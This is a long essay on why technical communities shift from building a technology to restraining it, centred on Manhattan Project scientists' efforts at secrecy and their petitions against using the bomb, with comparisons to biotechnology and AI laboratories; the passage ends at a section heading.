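# Why technical communities shift from building a technology to restraining it

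## What does it mean to shift from building a technology to restraining it?

In August 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard helped draft a letter, which Albert Einstein signed, asking President Franklin Roosevelt to speed up American research on nuclear chain reactions because they might lead to extremely powerful bombs. On 17 July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues on the American bomb project petitioned President Harry Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them.

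Other technical communities have made a similar shift. In 1974 molecular biologists asked their own field to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. Around 2002 some singularitarians, people who expected smarter-than-human intelligence to transform the world and were working to make that happen, began to put its dangers first. After 2022 leading machine learning researchers did the same. In September 2026 the heads of the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

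These episodes raise the questions of what persuades people with a stake in a technology to restrain it and whether that restraint lasts. We can ask both without assuming that restraint is wise. Paul Berg, the biochemist who led the 1974 appeal, said in 2007 that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks, though he still thought caution had been sensible given how little they knew.

### Minds, policies and splits

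A shift happens when people who were building or promoting a technology start to give priority to limiting its risks. This excludes lifelong opponents and people who look into a danger but keep the same priorities. For example, physicists on the Manhattan Project (the wartime bomb programme) asked whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could hardly test this by experiment, so they relied on calculations, judged the chance remote and went ahead. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* recounts how differently the participants remembered this. By one account, Arthur Compton, who led the project's Chicago laboratory, would have stopped if the odds were above roughly three in a million, while Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, called ignition "simply impossible".

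People can shift to restraining a technology while they continue to build it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that over a few months he had become convinced that companies must improve their models more slowly. Anthropic is still building AI, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published two months later, Amodei still called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

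People use "shift" for at least three different events. Sometimes individuals change their minds, as Amodei says he did. Sometimes a group changes its policy, which can happen without anyone changing their mind if the leadership turns over, a funder insists or regulation is expected. And sometimes dissenters leave and form a new group, as the former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic did. After a split there may be no more worried people than before, and the organisation they left has lost the members most likely to slow it down.

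Outsiders can easily mistake one of these for another because they mostly see public statements. When the laboratory heads endorsed a slower pace, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies they bind. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) raises much the same doubt about the biologists of the 1970s, who may have been visibly careful to head off harsher regulation. Statements alone probably cannot settle such doubts, and how people act once restraint starts to hurt them is better evidence.

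### The forms restraint takes

Restraint, in the broad sense, is any deliberate limit on a technology. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), keeps the word for a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely, but most of what worried practitioners have asked for is milder than that. The main forms are these:

- Secrecy, which limits what others can learn: in 1939 Szilard proposed that journals accept papers on nuclear fission but hold some of them back.
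- Delay, often through a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt to a defined class of work, such as the one the biologists called for in 1974.
- Containment, which lets work continue behind physical barriers, or in host organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory, as the biologists recommended in 1975.
- Limits on use, which leave the technology in existence and bind whoever owns it, as the 1945 petition tried to do.
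- Renunciation, or giving the thing up, as the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did with "death dust", a radiological weapon.

Different forms of restraint burden different people. Containment is expensive and inconvenient for a laboratory, but the laboratory still gets its results. Secrecy deprives scientists of credit for their discoveries. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, physicists eager for credit refused Szilard's first proposal, a plain halt to publication, so he devised the journal scheme to let physicists still establish who had found what. Scientists can manage secrecy, delay and containment at least partly through self-regulation, rules that practitioners write and enforce for their own field. A limit on use is harder for them to manage because it mainly burdens the technology's owner, possibly a great deal,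 and the builders may have no say once the technology is ready to use.

### The race argument

The race argument is that holding back is useless or harmful because a less careful rival will build the technology anyway. TIME gives the AI version: if a safer laboratory pauses, a more reckless one may end up controlling the future. The reasoning is older than AI. Einstein's 1939 letter, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reprints in *Albert Einstein, Leó Szilárd and the letter that led to Manhattan Project*, closes by noting that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), Szilard and his co-signers explained that they had feared an atomic attack against which the only defence might be an atomic counterattack, and that Germany's defeat had removed the danger. People drawn into building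 a technology by a race can therefore become free to object once the race ends.

The claim that restraining a technology is useless is separate from the claim that it is harmful, and is weaker than it sounds. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) objects to treating any temporary delay as no delay at all. Even a year may be worth having. She also doubts that economic pressure is as irresistible as the claim requires. For instance, countries have barely pursued the genetic modification of humans, although it might make them more competitive and no explicit agreement between them forbids it.

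Whether restraint does harm depends on who is ahead and by how much. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* distinguishes restraint that one developer can exercise alone from restraint that requires several to act together. A developer with a lead can "burn" it by using the extra time for safety without falling behind. Once the lead is gone, it must either get others to restrain themselves too or fall behind. Amodei accepts this limit and thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of Chinese ones.

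People who make the race argument often have in mind a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if neither had. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, argues that a sufficiently dangerous technology can produce a different game. Suppose two countries could each build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. The risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if one's own country builds it first, 60 per cent if the rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, it makes sense to rush too, because coming first lowers the risk and gives a better world if humanity survives. But if the rival is waiting, rushing raises the risk from 10 per cent to 50.

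A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let extinction be worth 0, a surviving world under one's own country's lead be worth 1, and a surviving world in which nobody rushed be worth *s*. Then:

- rushing while the rival waits is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5;
- waiting while the rival waits is worth 0.9 × *s*.

Waiting is better whenever *s* is more than about 0.56. A country could think the shared world only three-fifths as good as its own victory and still prefer to wait, if it trusted the other side to wait too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, one where both sides rush and one where both wait. Which one happens depends on what each side expects of the other, so loudly insisting that the rival will never cooperate can make cooperation less likely.

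The numbers are only an illustration, and Carlsmith does not claim that the real incentives favour slowing down. He points out that the model fails if one player does not believe in the danger, because that player will rush regardless and see no point in an agreement. The race argument therefore depends heavily on beliefs about the rival, which can be badly wrong. Einstein said after the war that if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb, he "would have never lifted a finger".

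### Judging whether a commitment lasts

The durability of a commitment depends on how far people obey it and whether it survives once keeping it requires greater sacrifices. If somebody loosened it, it also matters whether they did so because evidence showed less danger or because pressure grew.

Obedience is the easiest to establish, and even that can be uncertain. Sundaram writes that biologists kept to the 1974 moratorium "as far as it is possible to know", a fair qualification for work that can be done unnoticed on a laboratory bench. Obedience also proves little when keeping a promise takes little sacrifice. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic put off the main training of its next model until at least January. The company acknowledges that slowing down puts it at a competitive disadvantage. But *Anthropic hits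 pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its shares rose on the news, so investors, at least, have not yet penalized the company for the delay.

Why people loosen a rule matters more than the fact that they loosen it. American authorities gradually relaxed the recombinant DNA guidelines as the experiments turned out to be mostly safe. A rule that people relax on good evidence has not failed, because it limited the risk while they learned how large the risk was.

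GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's earlier commitment to halt development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as the result of two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". That remark justifies the change by pointing to competition and gives no reason to think the danger had shrunk.

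Most real cases will mix the two motives. It helps to ask whether anyone measured the feared harm between making the rule and relaxing it, and whether the rule was relaxed only for work that had proved safe or for everything at once.

A restraint can also last for decades without being a good one. Grace notes that the US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. That restraint may have led to a great many deaths.

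### Which cases get remembered

The famous cases are those in which somebody spoke up, because a community that had just as much reason to worry but said nothing leaves no petition for historians to find. The polygraph comes close to being such a case. In 1921 John Larson, a physiology student and police officer, was eager to use his new lie detector, and it spread long before anyone had shown that it was reliable. Scientists later helped keep it out of most courtrooms, but a 1983 US government report estimated that organisations outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year to screen people for jobs.

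This gap makes causes hard to identify. If every group that shifted had a respected leader or an alarming experiment, those look like causes, but silent groups may have had them too. Comparing people who shifted with colleagues who knew the same facts and did not shift partly solves this problem.

A different bias makes restraint look rarer than it is. Maas points out that weapons that were proposed but never built, such as the physicist Edward Teller's ten-gigaton bomb, survive only as footnotes. The famous cases therefore cannot show how often restraint happens. Maas separately lists about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, held back or abandoned, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* adds less famous ones, such as geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. But these lists cannot show how often experts shift, because many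 of the projects on them ended over cost, infighting or doubts that they would work, without any change of heart among the builders.

The cases in the table are therefore examples, not a representative sample. They include the dispute over H5N1 bird flu, which *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) counts among the precedents for self-regulation. They also include Active SETI, the deliberate sending of messages to possible extraterrestrials, because worried members of that community spoke up but never got an agreement.

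| Date | Group | Feared harm | What existed at the time | Restraint sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1944–45 | Manhattan Project scientists | Atomic attacks on cities; a post-war arms race | A bomb, ready by July 1945 | Conditions on use; international control |
| 1974 | Molecular biologists | New pathogens escaping from laboratories | Working techniques; no known harm | Moratorium, then containment |
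| About 2002 | Singularitarians | A superintelligence with aims that conflict with human interests | Theory only | Solving safety before building |
| From about 2005 | Part of the SETI community | Messages attracting hostile extraterrestrials | Transmitters; no sign of a listener | A halt until wide consultation |
| 2011–12 | Influenza researchers | Release or misuse of a more contagious H5N1 virus | Altered viruses in the laboratory | Limits on publication; a pause in experiments |
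| 2015 | Gene-editing researchers | Unsafe changes that children would inherit | CRISPR, a gene-editing tool already in wide use | A halt to editing embryos for pregnancy |
| 2023 | Machine learning researchers | Loss of control over advanced AI | Chatbots in wide public use | Moratorium on training stronger systems |
| 2026 | Heads of four AI laboratories | Rogue AI agents; cyberattacks; biological weapons | Models that outdo people in many domains | Slower gains in capability |

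The technologies in the table were at very different stages. The physicists had a finished weapon, the biologists had a technique that had hurt nobody, and the singularitarians had little beyond an argument. Their requests differed much less. None of these groups began by asking its whole field to stop permanently, and most wanted the work to continue in some form.

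## What turned some nuclear physicists against using the bomb they had built?

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about atomic bombs before anyone knew how to make one. He left Berlin in the spring of 1933, soon after Hitler took power. Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, recalled that in 1932 he had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, and had taken it as pure fiction. In September 1933 he read in a London newspaper that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed large-scale atomic energy as "moonshine". Soon afterwards, while crossing a street, he thought of a way to produce it. If a neutron, an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei, could split an atom of some element and release two neutrons, those two could split two more atoms, whose neutrons could split four, and so on. A large enough mass of the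 element would sustain the reaction.

Szilard did not know which element could sustain a nuclear chain reaction, or whether any could. He applied for a patent in 1934 anyway, and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He said he had read Wells and knew what publication would mean. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian told Grace, who wrote a 2015 study of Szilard, that he was mainly trying to get the British authorities to take an interest and pay for research. *New report*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of that study, treats the motive as unclear and concludes that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor won the military's attention.

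In 1935 Szilard suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists found the secrecy alien, suspected that Szilard was after money from his patent and thought his chain reaction would not work. They were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. Szilard was willing to act on a possibility before there was evidence for it, but his colleagues were not. Wellerstein sees no good reason why anyone in 1934 should have believed him.

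### A publication ban that nearly worked

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany found that neutrons split uranium. Leo Szilard, who was in New York, urged the physicists at Columbia University to keep their work on fission quiet. Enrico Fermi, the most eminent of them, answered "Nuts!" because he doubted that a splitting uranium nucleus would release enough neutrons to sustain a reaction. Each man thought he was the cautious one, Fermi because he played down an unlikely danger and Szilard because he assumed the danger was real and prepared for it.

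On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the same question. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to bombs and said he would cable if the Americans agreed on any steps to limit publication. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own fission experiments but not secrecy. When no cable came, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

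The Columbia physicists found the same thing independently and estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. On 15 March, as they were finishing their papers, German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the *Physical Review* to wait.

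On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists send their papers to journals but have printing delayed, and meanwhile circulate the manuscripts among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two leading British physicists promptly promised support. A group in Washington that had also seen neutrons from uranium agreed to hold back future papers. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, drafted instructions to his own institute, although he doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that secrecy would hold. The scheme now mainly needed the agreement of the French.

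Joliot and his colleagues refused to withhold their results. Joliot believed in the open fellowship of scientists, but the group also had practical doubts. As far as they knew, the proposal came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and they could hardly believe that every laboratory would obey such an unusual pact. They applied a version of the race argument to publication, fearing that if somebody broke the pact, the French would lose the credit for their work and perhaps the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which they expected long before any bomb. They also thought that private manuscripts would leak to Germany and the Soviet Union. And an American news release had given them the false impression that the Washington group had already announced the main result.

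Joliot cabled that he would publish. His group's next paper, published on 22 April, estimated three to four neutrons per fission, well above the true figure of about 2.5. It convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain George Thomson decided to warn his government, while German scientists wrote separately to the education ministry and the War Office. Weart concludes that Szilard's effort nearly succeeded and then "failed disastrously". Silence might have gained less time than that suggests, since Germans had discovered fission themselves.

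### How fear of Germany made Szilard a builder

After the publication ban failed, Szilard tried to get ahead of Germany as well as slow it down. He appealed to Roosevelt through the Einstein letter in August 1939 and later helped build the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago. He was still as afraid of the bomb as before, and he saw both hiding American results and speeding up American work as ways to stop Hitler from being the only one to have it.

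The letter had less effect than its fame suggests. It led to a small advisory committee, which paid for experiments. As Wellerstein told Grace, the decisive push came in 1941, when British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible and convinced Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research. The bomb-making programme began only in late 1942. So although Szilard saw the danger earlier than almost anyone, the United States would probably have built the bomb without his letter.

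Meanwhile Szilard kept working on secrecy. In February 1940 he asked the *Physical Review* to hold his own paper on how to build a reactor. He also asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it a good moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior Columbia physicist who had given up on secrecy a year earlier, had second thoughts and asked Fermi to keep the result quiet. German physicists later mismeasured carbon's neutron absorption, abandoned carbon and relied on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

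Szilard persuaded a Princeton physicist, Louis Turner, to delay another paper. Without knowing it, Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb, through the element later named plutonium. Then in June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a Berkeley paper on the first step of that route, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist who had just joined a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote to journal editors on his own initiative and proposed that they send him all papers on fission before publication. His committee would let harmless papers through and circulate sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Physicists whose papers were held back would get credit later, with the original date. Within a few weeks American physicists had stopped publishing anything sensitive on fission, without any government order.

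Breit's plan closely resembled the one that had failed the year before. The obvious difference was the war. German troops were overrunning France, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. It probably also helped that the request now came from the National Academy, whereas Szilard and Weisskopf had asked as private individuals, and that the censorship no longer required a foreign laboratory's agreement.

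It is unclear how much the silence achieved. Grace concluded, MIRI reports, that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may not have mattered much because unrelated problems left the Germans far behind. The silence backfired in the Soviet Union. Physicists there noticed fewer fission papers in the *Physical Review*, took this as confirmation that nuclear weapons were a grave possibility, and pressed Moscow harder, according to *Issues in Science and Technology*. Wellerstein still rates the secrecy campaign as Szilard's most important contribution because it grew into the wartime classification system, which its creators expected to be temporary.

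### What changed in 1944 and 1945

In January 1944, Szilard was still urging Vannevar Bush to speed up work on the bomb, according to *Leo Szilard*, a page by the US Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information. He argued in a letter that unless the United States used atomic weapons in the current war, the public would not understand their power and would not accept what peace required. Eighteen months later, he was collecting signatures for a petition against using the bomb on Japan.

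In between, Germany had lost. The first person to act on this was Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come with the British team to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay "Leaving the bomb project", dates his doubts to a dinner in March 1944, when General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany, and he felt he was betraying an ally. Bohr, who came to his room in the mornings to hear the BBC news, talked to him about the arms race he expected between East and West. By the end of 1944 it was evident that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, and Rotblat asked to leave.

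The laboratory's intelligence chief produced a file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could show that the agents had invented much of it, and the chief admitted that the file was worthless, but the chief forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that Rotblat was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

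Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined the project mainly because of Germany, and he later described why they stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the theory was right, and these scientists would debate the bomb's use only after the test. Others accepted that the bomb could save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and put off their objections until peacetime. Some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. He wrote this forty years later, partly from conversations long after the war, and as the one who left he was hardly a neutral judge. But the reasons he lists are ordinary, and only one depends on a view about Japan.

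Physicists in Chicago acted later than Rotblat but in greater numbers. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, attributes this partly to the pace of work. The Metallurgical Laboratory, the project's Chicago branch, had largely solved its main problems, and its staff began to discuss the postwar world. The Army ordered the younger scientists to meet only in twos and threes. They got round this by booking a small room with a large anteroom and holding the discussion among those supposedly waiting in the anteroom. At Los Alamos, everyone was racing to assemble the bombs. Few asked whether to go on once Germany was nearly beaten, although they knew that Japan lacked the resources to make such a weapon. Richard Feynman, who worked there, said near the end of his life that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he had joined.

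Spare time cannot be the whole explanation, since Szilard was in Chicago and would have protested wherever he worked. Germany's defeat also did little to sway the people in charge. In March 1945 Groves recorded that he and the Under Secretary of War agreed it would end the race but not the need to go ahead. He had also told the Under Secretary that if anyone backed away from using the bomb, it would ruin the reputations of everyone who had authorised the project.

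Some scientists had already tried to reach those people. In 1944 Bohr urged Roosevelt and Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, to consider sharing atomic technology openly with all nations, including the Soviet Union, to prepare for international control. Roosevelt listened sympathetically, but Churchill angrily rejected the idea. That September the two leaders signed a note in which they turned down Bohr's proposal and said they might, "after mature consideration", use the bomb against the Japanese. Einstein suggested that scientists themselves could inform their colleagues in key countries, but Bohr thought they should respect wartime security rules.

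Szilard had no more success. In March 1945 he wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt warning that an enemy could smuggle bombs into American cities by sea and truck, so the United States might be among the most vulnerable countries. Roosevelt died in April before they could meet. The new administration sent Szilard to James Byrnes, who would soon become secretary of state. By Szilard's account, Byrnes thought that an American bomb would make the Russians easier to manage in Eastern Europe.

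### The Franck Report and the reply

After Roosevelt's death, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, formed the Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy. On 1 June 1945 it agreed to recommend using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. It is unclear how much of this Arthur Compton told his staff in Chicago. National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) says he reported the committee's conclusions, while Byers thinks he mentioned the committee but left out its advice. Seven of the staff, including Szilard, wrote a paper for Stimson as a committee chaired by James Franck, a German émigré physicist. Physics Today's *James Franck science and conscience* suggests that Franck's work on Germany's chemical weapons in the First World War may have made him more alert to such questions.

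*The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years. British scientists knew the basic facts, Soviet physicists had understood them by 1940, and a country as large as the Soviet Union was very unlikely to lack uranium. The report also argued that having more bombs than a rival would not make America safe, because a weaker rival might be tempted to strike first and American industry and people were concentrated in relatively few cities. It estimated that ten tons of atomic explosives could devastate 500 square miles or more.

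Franck and his colleagues saw international control, backed by inspection, as the best remaining protection. They thought that every major country would want an agreement and that only mutual distrust could prevent one, so the way the world first learned of the bomb mattered enormously. A nation that had built the bomb secretly and dropped it without warning would struggle to persuade others that it wanted to abolish such weapons. Franck's group proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They did not rule out dropping it on Japan afterwards, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

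The Franck Report also addressed readers who thought international control was hopeless. It argued that if an arms race was coming anyway, the United States should want it to start as late as possible to have more time to extend its lead, and in that case even a demonstration might be a mistake. A surprise attack on Japan therefore looked unwise whether or not one expected an agreement. The argument is weaker on the lives that might be lost by waiting. The report doubted that the first bombs would make Japan surrender, and said that delay might save more American lives in future than it lost in the current war, but it did not estimate either number.

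According to the Franck Report, the scientists who were now reluctant to use the bomb had pushed for it because they were afraid Germany would build one and use it without moral restraint. A military censor inked out the next sentence. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, worked out most of it from a copy in the National Archives. The scientists had written that early, unannounced use might make other nations see the United States as a "nascent Germany", though Wellerstein is not quite sure of the word "nascent".

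The Interim Committee's Scientific Panel replied within a week. Its members were Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons, June 16, 1945* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), they could think of no technical demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". But they recommended telling Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it. They also said they had no special competence in political and military questions.

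The two groups of physicists had much the same technical knowledge and both cared about the postwar world, but they expected different things of a demonstration. Franck's committee wanted it to win the trust needed for an agreement, while the Panel asked whether it would make Japan surrender. The Panel also sympathised with colleagues who believed that military use of the bomb would help prevent war, and who cared more about that than about eliminating this one weapon. Szilard himself had made a similar argument to Bush in January 1944.

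Compton had forwarded the Franck Report with a covering note in which, as Byers points out, he wrongly complained that it ignored the lives the bomb might save. Franck's committee had discussed those lives and decided that the long-term danger might count for more. By Compton's account, Lawrence was reluctant to endorse the Panel's advice, but the others persuaded him. On 21 June the Interim Committee held to its earlier decision. One member, the naval under-secretary Ralph Bard, opposed using the bomb without warning and went to see Truman to argue that the United States did not need to invade Japan.

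### The Chicago poll

In July 1945 Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, to find out what its scientists thought. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) told Compton that he had taken the questions in person to eight section chiefs, who showed them individually to some members of their groups. Each voter put the number of one option in an envelope. The 150 people who took part were about two-thirds of the eligible academic staff.

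| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing a prompt surrender at the least cost in American lives | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
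| 4. Make no military use of the bomb, but demonstrate it publicly | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

People have added up these votes in at least four ways:

- Options 1 and 2 make 61 per cent. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, took this as the share in favour of using the bomb on Japan in a military setting.
- Options 2 and 3 make 72 per cent, the share who wanted a demonstration and another chance to surrender before full use. Gest, in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, considers this the correct summary.
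- Options 2, 3 and 4 make 83 per cent, which is presumably how Mitchell, in *The First Nuclear Protest*, gets "over 80%" in favour of a demonstration.
- Options 1, 2 and 3 make 87 per cent, the share who accepted some sort of military use.

All four sums include the 69 votes for option 2, but the ballot did not define "military demonstration in Japan", which could have meant an explosion over an empty bay or an attack on a naval base. Compton seems to have interpreted the phrase broadly. According to JF Ptak Science Books (2008), when Washington asked for his own view, he said he agreed with the majority and that the United States should use the bomb, but no more drastically than necessary.

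Only 23 of the 150 scientists polled chose to use the bomb in the militarily most effective way from the start, so the poll gives little support to an unannounced attack on a city. But 19 ruled out military use altogether, which is also a small minority. Most scientists, even at the laboratory best known for its dissent, objected to how the government might use the bomb but were prepared to see it used in the end.

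### What happened to the petition

Szilard's first petition was stronger than most of his colleagues would accept. The 3 July version, as quoted by Portside, called atomic bombs "a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and asked Truman not to use them in the current phase of the war. Szilard (1945), in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, told colleagues at other sites that he was appealing to "purely moral considerations". He compared Manhattan Project scientists to Germans who had failed to protest Nazi crimes, but wrote that those Germans would have risked their lives by speaking, while the scientists risked only the displeasure of their superiors.

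Colleagues objected to the wording, so in the final version of 17 July, Szilard and his 69 co-signers asked only for conditions on the bomb's use. They also added a practical argument to the moral one, warning that the first nation to use atomic bombs for destruction might bear responsibility for "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". The signers included Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, as well as junior chemists, biologists, research assistants and a technician.

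Wigner took a copy of the petition to Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, where Gest signed as a young chemist. Gest later found an Oak Ridge version in the archives with 67 signatures, which asked the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb before using it without restriction. Military officers stopped that version from circulating, saying it revealed that a usable bomb was close. The Oak Ridge signatures are only partly independent evidence of unease among the scientists, because Gest's group had moved there from Chicago in 1943.

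The petition failed at Los Alamos. Teller had meant to circulate it, but later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it by arguing that scientists had no business exerting political pressure. Only a month earlier, Oppenheimer had signed the Panel's advice on how to use the bomb. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) quotes Teller as saying he was ashamed of giving in. But Gest mentions that a historian doubts this account, because other evidence suggests that Teller had agreed with Oppenheimer all along.

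Under pressure from colleagues, Szilard sent the Chicago petition through official channels. He gave it to Compton on 19 July. Compton passed it to Nichols, who forwarded it to Groves on 25 July with a letter citing the poll as evidence that the scientists broadly supported the existing plans. Groves's office delivered it to Stimson's office on 1 August, five days before the attack on Hiroshima. Stimson's staff filed it, and Truman never saw it. According to a 1946 War Department memorandum, the staff saw no useful purpose in sending it to the White House, since the proper authorities had already settled the question and the scientists had been able to give their views through the Panel.

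Truman would probably not have changed his mind if he had seen Szilard's petition. Historians cited by Byers believe he decided on 1 June, after talking to Byrnes, to use the bomb. Szilard had told his colleagues from the start that the petition might have little chance of influencing events, and that he wanted their opposition on record.

Szilard underestimated the risk to those who signed his petition. Groves looked for evidence he could use to punish Szilard but found none. Most signatories left weapons work after the war, some because they could not get security clearance and others because they objected to the work. When Szilard tried to publish the petition after Hiroshima, Groves had it classified as secret again. An officer explained to Szilard that readers might conclude there had been dissension on the project. The government did not release the petition until 1958.

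## What did the atomic scientists achieve after 1945, and how long did it last?

After Hiroshima, the scientists who had objected to the bomb in private could argue publicly. Few did for the first two months, because the War Department had asked them for "the greatest possible reserve" (Drueding, *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, 2004). On 3 October 1945, the department released the May-Johnson Bill, which would have put atomic energy under military control and extended wartime secrecy into peacetime. By the end of the month, scientists from every major Manhattan Project laboratory had gathered in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists.

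Most of the scientists in the movement were young. Of 23 delegates at the Federation's office that November, only six were 35 or older. Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton, who had advised using the bomb on Japan, stayed out of the movement, as did James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior wartime science administrator. All five already had influence with the government.

The movement told the public that there was no secret to keep, because foreign physicists could work out how to make a bomb within a few years. It also said that there was no defence against the bomb and that only world control of atomic energy could make anyone safe. Critics kept asking the scientists to stick to established facts. Drueding thinks the scientists were unable or unwilling to separate their physics from their politics. It is hard to see how they could have, because the case for world control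 rested on the technical claims.

By early 1946 the Federation had nearly 3,000 members. The Chicago group had started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 1945, and *One World or None*, a book of essays by Einstein, Bohr, Szilard and others, sold about 100,000 copies. Einstein also chaired the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which set out to raise $1 million for public education. *Once More Into the Breach* (Mian, Prager and von Hippel, 2021) cites polls from the days after Hiroshima in which more than 80 per cent of Americans approved of the bombing, so the scientists had many people to persuade.

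### Civilian control

The scientists' first victory was over the May-Johnson Bill. The House committee handling the bill had planned a single day of hearings, but by December 1945 the protests had essentially defeated it. Senator Brien McMahon, an ally of the movement, introduced a bill much closer to what the scientists wanted. Congress tightened McMahon's bill as relations with the Soviet Union worsened, and some scientists who disliked the changes were portrayed as potential spies. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It gave bombs, reactors and nuclear materials to an Atomic Energy Commission run by five civilians and advised by a General Advisory Committee of scientists and engineers. The act also kept the strict secrecy that the movement had hoped to loosen.

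Civilian control has lasted 80 years, and a civilian department still builds American nuclear weapons. But the Act restrained the Army more than it restrained the bomb. In 1954 Hans Bethe wrote a history of these years, *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb* (Bethe, 1982), which remained classified until about 1980. He says that the commission and its advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, took up weapons as their most important task as soon as they started work in 1947. McMahon himself later chaired the congressional committee that oversaw the commission, and in 1949 he used that position to press for the hydrogen bomb.

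### Why international control failed

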